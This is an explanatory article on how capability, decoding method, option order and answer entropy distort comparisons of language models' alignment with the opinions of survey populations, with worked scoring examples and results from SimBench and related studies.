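# Controlling for capability when comparing language models' alignment with different populations

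## What is alignment with a population, and how can capability distort it?

Researchers compare language models' answers with opinion surveys to find out whose views a model resembles. The questions are ones on which people disagree, such as whether men make better business executives than women. A model's alignment with a population is how closely its answers match the distribution of answers that a country or demographic group gave. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that matching some groups may be undesirable, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

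*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, an older and a newer OpenAI model, to 144 questions from an international survey. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, GPT-5 scored 0.883 for alignment with Germany and GPT-3.5 scored 0.799. GPT-5 may have opinions closer to those of Germans, or it may just read the questions better and give more sensible answers.

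Other results in the same paper give some support to the second explanation. GPT-5 also came closer to China (0.835 against 0.782), and it had the highest average over all 66 countries and regions. GPT-3.5 was inconsistent on religious belief and on democracy, where only half of its answers fell on the same side, while the other models were fully consistent, but that check used only six questions. A model can also become more similar to most countries at once by moving towards the worldwide average, which would be a real change in its opinions.

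The same doubt applies to most comparisons between models, because models usually differ in capability. Capability here means general ability at tasks with right answers, which benchmark scores usually summarise.

### How a base model becomes a tuned model

Developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict text, mostly from the internet. Given a survey question, it produces a likely continuation. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes the two stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts and responses so that it follows instructions. In preference optimization, they take responses that people or another model have ranked and train the model to make the preferred ones more likely. Some developers first train a separate reward model to predict the rankings,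 then train the language model to score well on it (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Others train the language model directly on the ranked pairs.

Both stages can change a model's opinions and capability together, because the examples and rankings that teach it to understand requests may also carry the views of the people who supplied them. The gain in understanding can also differ between groups of speakers. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English, and asked for the secret word. The base model Mistral 7B got about 8% right in every dialect. One version of supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers.

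### The surveys

Most of the human answers come from three collections of questions. OpinionQA, built by Santurkar and colleagues, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as guns, privacy and health. The questions come from 15 Pew Research Center polls, and the collection includes the answers of 60 US demographic groups.

GlobalOpinionQA, introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), extends the idea to countries. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One asks whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Most of the questions were asked in only a few countries. When Ryan and colleagues kept only those answered in all of seven countries from different regions, 245 remained. Anthropic's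 *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) also warns that the questions were not designed for language models, so their validity as a test of models may be limited.

Many researchers use the World Values Survey directly. It began in 1981 and covers topics including religion, gender, trust, migration and corruption. For the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, national teams aimed for effective samples of at least 1,000 or 1,200 adults, depending on population, and 1,500 in the largest and most diverse countries. They translated the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak. Most interviews were face to face, but Canadian and Dutch respondents answered online, so some differences between countries may come from the mode of interview. An eighth wave started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned into 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies'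 *World Values Survey* page.

### Turning a model's answers into a distribution

Each person in a survey gives one answer, and the shares of people choosing each option make up the country's distribution. A model has to produce a comparable set of shares.

One method is to read first-token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After a question with lettered options, the researcher takes only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescales them to add up to one. For models that reason in writing before they answer, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) measures these probabilities after the reasoning ends. The probabilities are often concentrated on a single option. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while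 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy.

Repeated sampling means asking the question many times and counting the answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used either five draws per question or five rewordings of it. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that whether answers are sampled can decide the result. A small Mistral model, prompted to reason first, differed from average American answers by a mean squared difference of 0.022 under sampling. When it always produced the most likely continuation, the difference was 0.188. The human populations in the same paper differ from each other by 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). Changing the decoding method therefore moved the model from about as close to Americans as another Western population is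 to farther from them than any two countries in the paper are from each other.

A researcher can also ask for a verbalized distribution, in which the model writes out a percentage for each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the methods on models told to answer as a given group. GPT-4's average distance from the true answers was 0.550 with first-token probabilities and 0.229 with verbalized distributions. A uniform baseline, which gives every option the same share, scored 0.363. Whether GPT-4 did better or worse than the baseline therefore depended on how the researchers extracted its answers.

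The methods also measure different things. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) treats first-token probabilities as a measure of what a model would answer and verbalized distributions as a measure of what it knows about a group. When three models predicted countries' answers, the two methods gave different most likely options on 37% of questions. Capability can still affect both. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), the models that simulated a population well through repeated sampling also tended to describe it well in percentages. The main exceptions were models built specifically to imitate human behaviour.

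### Scoring one question by hand

Suppose a question has four ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". A country's shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

Total variation distance adds up the differences option by option and halves the sum. With p for the country's shares and m for the model's:

TV = ½ Σ |p − m| = ½ (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.30

In other words, 30% of the model's answers would have to move to another option. The measure takes no account of how far they move. If everyone in a country chose "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would score as badly as one that always chose "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore preferred the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting one step between neighbouring options. For ordered options it equals the sum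 of the differences between running totals. The country's running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model's are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0:

W = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6

Alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.6 / 3 = 0.80

Here N is the number of options, and N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A model's alignment with a group is the average of this figure over all questions.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, h = (p + m) / 2:

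JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p / h) + ½ Σ m log₂(m / h)

The midpoint is 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The first sum is 0.078 and the second is 0.121 (an option with a share of zero adds nothing), so JSD is 0.099 and one minus JSD is 0.90. Ryan and colleagues report one minus the divergence, while Durmus and colleagues report one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence. The same answers score 0.68 on that scale.

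| Measure | This model | Uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein alignment (higher is closer) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| One minus Jensen–Shannon divergence (higher is closer) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One minus Jensen–Shannon distance (higher is closer) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Total variation distance (lower is closer) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Scores from papers with different measures are therefore not comparable. Some studies also mix measures. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation for unordered ones. The right-hand column shows a more serious problem. The uniform baseline beats the model on every measure, even though the model put the most popular answer first, and near-random answers like the baseline's can look closer to some groups than to others.

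### Default opinions and prediction on request

A model gives its default opinions when a researcher asks only the survey question, but it predicts a group's answers when the prompt asks for them, as in "How would someone from Russia respond?" Wedgwood and colleagues tested several framings on 101 questions. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict the answer of a person from a given country moved its answers 0.073 closer to that country's real answers, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. Merely mentioning that the user came from the country moved them 0.007 closer. The framing mattered much less for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers moved 0.019 closer with the first framing and 0.018 with the second.

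Capability should matter most when a model predicts a population's answers, because those predictions can be checked against survey results. Durmus and colleagues asked a model about sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when prompted to answer as someone from Russia. About 31% of Russians chose that option, so the second figure is an error about Russians, regardless of the model's default opinions. Default opinions have no right answer, but capability can still affect them, for example when a model misreads a question or answers inconsistently.

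GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 differ in the expected way. The table below gives the scores that Liu and colleagues found with English prompts in their 2025 paper, with the difference between the two countries added.

| Model and prompt | Germany | China | Germany minus China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, default | 0.799 | 0.782 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, on request | 0.819 | 0.785 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, default | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.05 |
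| GPT-5, on request | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.02 |

Naming China raised GPT-5's alignment score with China by 0.06 but barely changed GPT-3.5's. GPT-5 evidently had information about Chinese opinion that its default answers did not reflect.

### Alignment level and alignment gap

Each score in the two middle columns is an alignment level, which is a model's score with one group. The last column shows the alignment gap, which is the model's score with one group minus its score with another. A model can score higher than another model with both groups and still have a larger gap between them. GPT-5 had the higher level with both countries and, by default, also the larger gap in Germany's favour.

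Santurkar and colleagues' results for American ideological groups provide a clearer example. Ada, a small base model, scored 0.798 with liberals and 0.810 with conservatives. Text-davinci-003, a much more capable tuned model, scored 0.721 and 0.683. Ada was closer to liberals than text-davinci-003 was, but it was closer still to conservatives, by 0.012. Only text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to conservatives, by 0.038. Determining which model is more liberal therefore requires comparing these gaps, not just the models' scores with liberals.

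Capability should distort a model's alignment levels more than the gaps between them. Suppose a model often misreads questions, and this lowers its alignment with every group by 0.05. Subtracting one level from another removes the loss, so the gaps don't change. But the loss cancels only to the extent that it is equal across groups. If a model performs better on questions about Germany than about China, or in American English than in Nigerian English, that difference in capability will affect its gaps too.

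### Confounder or mediator

A causal diagram helps show what adjusting for capability would do. Its four variables are training, opinions, capability and the measured score. Arrows run from training to opinions and capability, because the same data and tuning shape both. Arrows also run from opinions and capability to the score. Capability affects the score because a model that misunderstands the questions or the answer format gives answers that poorly reflect whatever leanings it has.

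When a researcher uses scores to compare the opinions of two models, capability is a confounder. It varies along with opinions, because training affects both, and it also affects the score directly. If it isn't controlled for, two models with the same leanings can look different. The natural remedy is to hold capability fixed.

Now suppose the researcher asks how much tuning changed a model's alignment with Germany. Tuning may change the score partly by changing the model's capability, for instance if the tuned model now answers in the required format. Capability is then a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Holding it fixed removes this part of tuning's effect and leaves only the part that came by other routes, including changed opinions. Someone who suspects that tuning gave the model the raters' views needs to know the remaining effect, while a company choosing a model for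 German users may care more about the whole effect.

The diagram may also be missing an arrow from capability to a model's default opinions. For example, a model that learns more from its training text might end up with different opinions. Adjusting for capability would then remove some real differences in opinion along with the measurement errors.

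## How closely does matching a population's answers follow general capability?

Capability needs controlling for only if it is correlated with alignment scores. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the two are related in *SimBench*, a benchmark they built from 20 existing datasets. They tested 45 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size).

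Several of the datasets are opinion surveys, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and Afrobarometer. Others record how people resolved moral dilemmas, chose between gambles, rated jokes or described their personalities. The participants come from more than 130 countries, but every question is in English, so that a model's command of other languages does not affect its score. In 7,167 test cases, the model must predict how a dataset's whole population answered, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another 6,343 cases, from five large surveys, cover narrower groups such as people aged 30 to 49.

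### How SimBench scores a model

Each prompt describes a group and tells the model that it is that group. Tuned models then write a verbalized distribution, while for base models the researchers read the first-token probabilities. The score compares the model's total variation distance from the human answers with the distance of the uniform baseline:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(model, people) / TV(uniform, people))

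A perfect prediction scores 100, the uniform baseline scores 0, and a prediction worse than the baseline scores below 0. In the earlier example with four options, the model's distance was 0.30 and the baseline's was 0.20, so the model would score 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.20) = −50. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the baseline's average distance over the whole dataset, because its distance on a single question is zero when people split evenly between the options.

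Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5 each. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform baseline. The best models matched people's answers most closely on ordinary opinion surveys, scoring up to about 60 on OpinionQA. But even these models often did worse than the baseline on Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and the funniness of jokes.

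### Size, reasoning and benchmark scores

Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added a similar number of points. The tuned Llama 3.1 models fit this pattern well, scoring −0.15 at 8 billion parameters, 16.56 at 70 billion and 28.40 at 405 billion, or about five points per doubling over both steps. Other models were less regular. The tuned Gemma 3 models gained 20 points between 4 billion and 12 billion parameters and nothing between 12 billion and 27 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 dropped from 4.12 at 8 billion to 1.21 at 70 billion.

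Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could use 4,000 tokens to reason first, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.27 points from the same prompt, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained 1.22 points from a higher reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation poorly imitates people who answer by instinct. Reasoning may also be unable to supply facts the model never learned about a population.

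For eight of the models, the researchers found published scores on five capability benchmarks and correlated them with the SimBench scores. The last column below adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from each correlation and the number of models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SimBench | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.94 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
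| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.88 |

The usual way to find such an interval is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the correlation onto a scale where its error is roughly normal. For MMLU-Pro, using the unrounded correlation of 0.939:

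z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.939 / 0.061) ≈ 1.73

standard error = 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √5 ≈ 0.447

z ± 1.96 × 0.447 ≈ 0.85 to 2.61

Transforming the two ends of the interval back gives correlations of 0.69 and 0.99. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two scores have in common, which is 88% at the central estimate but could be anywhere from 48% to 98%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the eight models as independent, and models that share a developer or training data aren't independent.

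The order of the benchmarks makes sense, since predicting survey answers depends more on knowledge of people than on mathematical skill. But eight models are too few to establish that order, which matters when choosing a benchmark to adjust for.

SimBench also measures only how well models predict a group's answers when asked to, since every prompt names a population. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that capability affects this ability, but it does not show that the opinions models express when no population is named follow capability.

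### The benefit differs between populations

Hu and colleagues also tested prompts that narrow the population to a specific group. They compared each model's score for the general population with its score for the group on the same question. The top five models all scored lower for groups, by 1.27 to 4.61 points on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, did not have the smallest drop. It lost 3.13 points, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.27.

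| Type of group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

These losses are probably larger than they would be on typical questions, because the researchers selected questions on which groups differed most. The size of those differences may also explain part of the ranking. If men and women answer a question similarly, a model can ignore the word "women" and lose little. It would lose much more by ignoring how often people attend religious services when the question is about faith.

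The relationship with capability also varies by country. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) tested 35 base models from seven families on World Values Survey questions, with prompts that described a group by country, age, education and other traits. A single capability score, combining results on more than a dozen benchmarks, explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Even the Canadian figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, well below SimBench's 0.94.

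This is probably because some countries appear much more often in models' training text. Ziems and colleagues counted mentions of each country's ten largest cities in a sample of one billion tokens of web text. The more often a country's cities appeared, the better a model's general capability predicted its accuracy for that country (a rank correlation of 0.8).

In the same paper, the researchers also ran a more controlled experiment on 85 smaller base models that shared an architecture and a source of training text, and differed only in size and amount of training. Among these models, however, predictions improved steadily with computing power even for Myanmar, where it explained about 90% of the variation in error. The two results are compatible if accuracy for Myanmar depends on how much text about Myanmar a model was trained on. Models trained on the same source learn more about Myanmar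 with more training, but general benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much text about Myanmar different developers used.

Such unequal gains do not cancel out when a model's alignment with two populations is compared. If a more capable model improves its predictions for Canada more than for Pakistan, its alignment gap in Canada's favour will grow for reasons unrelated to its opinions.

### Predicting percentages and answering as individuals

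Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (November 2026) still cites 40.80 as the score of the best current models. Tests of newer models use other questions, and their results depend heavily on what the model has to produce.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separately tested two tasks using 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one, the model estimated the percentage of Americans, or of a group such as Republicans, who chose each option. In the other, it answered many times in its own words as an individual member of the group, and a second model sorted these replies into the answer options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers (lower is better). The uniform baseline's distance was 0.271.

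| Tuned model | Estimating percentages | Answering as individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |

Larger models were better at estimating percentages, as in SimBench. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 48 by SimBench's formula. But larger models did no better when they answered as individuals, and all three did worse than the baseline. The tuned models' replies were too alike, and sampling with more randomness did not fix this.

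*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a similar difference between the two tasks on World Values Survey questions. When models wrote out percentages, their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was about 0.04, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 when they gave single answers.

When researchers pool the answers of simulated individuals, more capable models can do worse. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared twelve models on 30 tests based on published studies. Each model played hundreds of people with different ages, incomes and education, and the score measured how well the pooled answers matched the findings of the original study. GPT-4.1, which was among the best models on SimBench, came last with 50.36 out of 100. Its smaller version GPT-4.1 Mini scored 60.96, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 63.63. GPT-5 scored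 60.02 with minimal reasoning and 59.07 with more. The differences are modest, and many of the tests concern behaviour rather than opinions, but there is no sign in these scores that capability helps.

Much newer models have the same problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models received each real respondent's demographic profile, including party and ideology, and answered as that person. GPT-6.1 Sol exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans by a factor of 2.23 and kept only 0.41 of the spread of answers within each party. On the same survey, the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B exaggerated the gap by a factor of 1.84 and kept 0.91 of the spread. GPT-6.1 Sol gave all of a person's answers at once, which may account for some of the difference. If the pattern holds, however, a more capable model can show larger differences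 between groups because it relies more on stereotypes.

Results from economic games are also mixed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a game in which players guess how far ahead their opponent is thinking. Qwen3 models' distance from human choices fell from 0.637 at 4 billion parameters to 0.062 at 32 billion. On other outcomes, larger models were further from people, and the direction of the size effect varied even between model families from the same developer.

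### Small models tuned on survey data

A model without much general capability can also match a survey closely if it has trained on the right data. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. They first used about 44,000 interview dialogues and 411,000 survey records from the United States, Europe and China. They then tuned it on some records from each test survey and tested it on others.

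The tuned model matched groups' real answers much more closely than Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. On the US General Social Survey, its Wasserstein distance from those answers was 0.18, compared with 1.11 for the larger model, even though the larger model had three worked examples in its prompt. On a Chinese household survey, the distances were 0.07 and 1.80. The small model was also better at predicting individuals, getting 52% of answers right on the American survey, compared with 36% for the larger model. In SimBench, where neither model had this extra training, the 72B model did better, scoring 27.61 to the 7B model's 6.36.

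Most of the improvement came from training on the test surveys themselves. When Lin and colleagues left out the second stage, the small model's distance on their new survey was 2.00, no better than the original Qwen2.5-7B's 1.85. Its accuracy on individuals rose from 16% to 36%, so the broader training helped with individual predictions. The comparison also put the 72B model at a disadvantage, because the researchers counted one predicted answer per person instead of asking for percentages.

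Some evidence suggests that this kind of tuning can carry over to new material. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 social science experiments, then tested it on 15 unseen experiments. They measured effects relative to how much people's answers vary. The tuned model's average error was 0.224, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had errors of at least 1.254. Models whose simulated people answer too much alike will exaggerate effects on this scale, and the training specifically rewarded a realistic spread of answers. These were effects of experimental treatments, though, not differences between countries or demographic groups.

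Two models with the same MMLU-Pro score may therefore differ greatly in alignment because one has trained on survey answers, and adjusting for the benchmark would not remove that difference. A model that closely matches a population's answers to each question may still not represent that population well. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, studied a model with versions tuned on Reddit posts by groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. It matched the groups' answers to individual World Values Survey questions better than a model told to play a member of each group. But it was slightly worse at reproducing which answers go together across groups, and neither model came close to the human pattern.

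## Can a model that answers almost at random seem aligned with one group?

Suppose a yes-or-no question splits group A 55/45 and group B 80/20. A model that doesn't understand the question may answer 50/50. Its total variation distance is 0.05 from A and 0.30 from B, so it looks closely aligned with A. A more capable model that answers 75/25 is 0.20 from A and 0.05 from B, so it looks aligned with B. Better comprehension alone could therefore change which group a model appears more aligned with.

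Partial comprehension can do the same. Imagine a model that says yes 75% of the time when it reads the question properly, but guesses at random in a share g of cases. Its overall share of yes answers is:

0.75 (1 − g) + 0.5 g = 0.75 − 0.25 g

The halfway point between the two groups is 67.5%, which the model reaches when g is 0.3. The model looks closer to B if it guesses less often than that and closer to A if it guesses more often. Subtracting one alignment level from the other doesn't remove this error, because guessing raises the model's alignment with A and lowers its alignment with B.

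Guessing favours group A because A's members divide more evenly between the options. The usual measure of evenness is entropy. With p for the share choosing each option and N for the number of options:

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ N

Entropy is 1 when all options are equally common and 0 when everyone gives the same answer. Group A's entropy is 0.99 and group B's is 0.72.

### The census experiment

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make this criticism of survey comparisons in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, and read the first-token probabilities. The questions ask for facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and income. The entropy of human answers varies greatly from question to question. For example,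 people split almost evenly on sex, but nearly everyone answers no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

The base models' answers barely reflected these differences. Each model's entropy was similar from question to question, and larger models had higher entropy on all of them. Much of this came from the letters in front of the options. The researchers measured each model's bias towards "A" by presenting the options in every possible order:

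A-bias = average probability of "A" − 1/N

An unbiased model would score zero. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often put nearly all their probability on one letter. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could turn GPT-2's apparent population from mostly male to mostly female. The bias may come from how often "A" begins an English sentence. When the researchers labelled an option "I" instead of "B", small models favoured "I".

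Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the different orders. For base models of every size, the averaged answers had an entropy close to 1 on every question, as one would expect if the models responded to the letter and ignored the content. A model that always gives "A" a probability of 90% answers 90/10 in one order and 10/90 in the other, which averages to 50/50. In the opening example, such a model would look aligned with group B before averaging and with group A afterwards, without having any opinion on the question.

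Tuned models' averaged answers were less uniform but not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The entropy of a group's answers then largely determined how well models seemed to align with it. All the models looked most aligned with the US states whose residents' answers were most evenly spread. The same relationship held on the Pew and World Values Survey questions that earlier alignment studies had used. The researchers concluded that alignment scores reflect the human groups more than the models.

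### Santurkar and colleagues' groups reconsidered

Santurkar and colleagues found that base models aligned best with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. OpenAI's tuned models aligned best with liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. All nine models they tested aligned relatively poorly with widowed people and those aged 65 or over. The researchers suggested that base models imitate the people who write on the internet. They also noted that the groups the tuned models aligned with resembled the raters OpenAI had described, who were mostly young and college-educated.

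Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the base models. On the same Pew questions, lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics give the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while widowed people and those over 65 give the least even in theirs. Another of Santurkar and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Ada, the smallest of their models with 350 million parameters, scored higher than the other eight with nearly every group. Near-random answers would produce this result, and the least capable model is unlikely to have reflected American opinion best.

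Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the tuned models' shift towards liberal and wealthy groups could be an artefact too, but the evidence for this is weaker. They left OpenAI's models out of their tests on the Pew questions because of the cost. Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with the options shuffled. The table shows alignment gaps calculated from their scores. A positive number means the model was closer to the first group in the heading.

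| Model and option order | Under $30,000 minus over $100,000 | No high school diploma minus postgraduate | Conservative minus liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (base), original | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| Ada (base), shuffled | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Davinci (base), original | 0.024 | 0.026 | −0.001 |
| Davinci (base), shuffled | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Text-davinci-003 (tuned), original | −0.016 | −0.032 | −0.038 |
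| Text-davinci-003 (tuned), shuffled | −0.018 | −0.039 | −0.047 |

Shuffling the options barely changed the base models' gaps in income and education. The entropy explanation predicts this, since shuffling doesn't change how evenly each human group's answers are spread. But text-davinci-003's gaps, which run in the opposite direction, also remained, and all three grew slightly. Near-random answers would have moved this model closer to poorer people, whose answers are more evenly spread.

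Text-davinci-003 didn't spread its probability evenly either, and on most questions it put more than 99% on one option. A model that picks a single option at random is no closer on average to high-entropy groups than to other groups, at least in total variation distance. Its distance from a group is one minus the share of the group that chose the same option, which averages 1 − 1/N for every group when there are N options. In the opening example, its distance would be 0.45 or 0.55 from A and 0.20 or 0.80 from B, an average of 0.5 for each group.

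Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is less neutral. With four ordered options, a random pick is on average 1.0 step from someone who chose a middle option and 1.5 steps from someone who chose an end. Random answers would therefore probably seem closer to moderates, but text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals (0.721) than to moderates (0.705). Random answers of either kind can't easily explain its lean towards liberals.

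The size of the change between base and tuned models is less certain. On income, the gap moved from 0.024 for davinci to −0.016 for text-davinci-003, a change of 0.040. If davinci's lean towards poorer people was an artefact of its evenly spread answers, more than half of this change is just that artefact disappearing.

### Order and format effects in larger models

Most of the 43 models in the census experiment are small by current standards, and the largest open models already gave different results. On the Pew questions, the alignment scores of Llama 2 70B Chat and two tuned Llama 3 models did not follow the groups' entropy before averaging over option orders. Of the models tested on those questions, these three were trained with the most computing power.

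Order still strongly affects the answers of small tuned models. When Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scale for models with about 3.5 billion parameters, average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human surveys usually show only modest order effects. Models also respond to changes that people ignore. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models, and all of them changed their answers significantly after edits that should have made no difference.

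When questions have right answers, more capable models show less position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes earlier research on 41 model versions, in which how often reordering the options changed a model's choice depended on the model's accuracy and uncertainty. A separate test of four commercial models could detect position bias only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for the bias to show. Opinion questions have no right answers, so even a very capable model might choose by position if it has no strong leaning.

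*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that question format strongly affected the answers of five much bigger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The study used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with four-point scales. One test reversed the order of the options, and another asked for the option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. Two researchers could therefore match the same model with different countries because they listed the options in opposite orders.

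Khan and colleagues also showed that leaving out an option can create a preference. An earlier study had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Without that option, it again ranked the countries. Its neutral answers were perfectly consistent, so it wasn't answering at random, but the forced choice made it look partial. Khan and colleagues caution that alignment may be stable in some settings and that their results don't make such evaluations invalid in principle.

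Some measurements of recent models are more stable. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 224 short scenarios with two defensible choices. The choices reflect different values, such as more secular or more religious ones. The study varied the model's role and the topic for all 20 models, and the language and sampling temperature for eleven. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking was much more stable than would be expected by chance. Models that answered at random would not keep their ranking so consistently.

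However, the main experiment always presented the two choices in the same order. Among the 141 items whose direction the researchers could classify automatically, the choice that counted towards the score came second in 129. A model that consistently preferred the second option would therefore have a consistent score, and the ranking could partly reflect such preferences. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a test with the order reversed. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effects, but the records of its sample size and results have been lost.

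A model may also agree with every statement, regardless of content. Didenko and colleagues cite research by Meyer and colleagues on 56 tuned models and 29 psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires include reversed items, so someone who agrees with one statement should disagree with its opposite. People's scores on the two kinds of item were negatively correlated, as they should be (−0.69 to −0.82), but the models' scores were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Response habits explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. A model that agrees with everything gives steady answers and can look aligned with whichever group agrees most often with the survey's statements.

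### Do verbalized distributions avoid the problem?

The entropy explanation applies most directly to evenly spread answers. When recent tuned models choose a single option, their answers are usually too concentrated instead. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B chose destinations for air travellers. Its repeated single choices covered very few destinations, but it produced a varied distribution when it wrote out the probabilities. Liu and colleagues used verbalized distributions partly because first-token probabilities are similarly concentrated.

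Verbalized distributions are also more accurate in most tests that ask models to predict people's answers, including the one by Meister and colleagues. In *BehaviorBench*, most general-purpose models were closer to human answers when they described the distribution than when researchers sampled them repeatedly. So these percentages contain information about people, at least for capable models.

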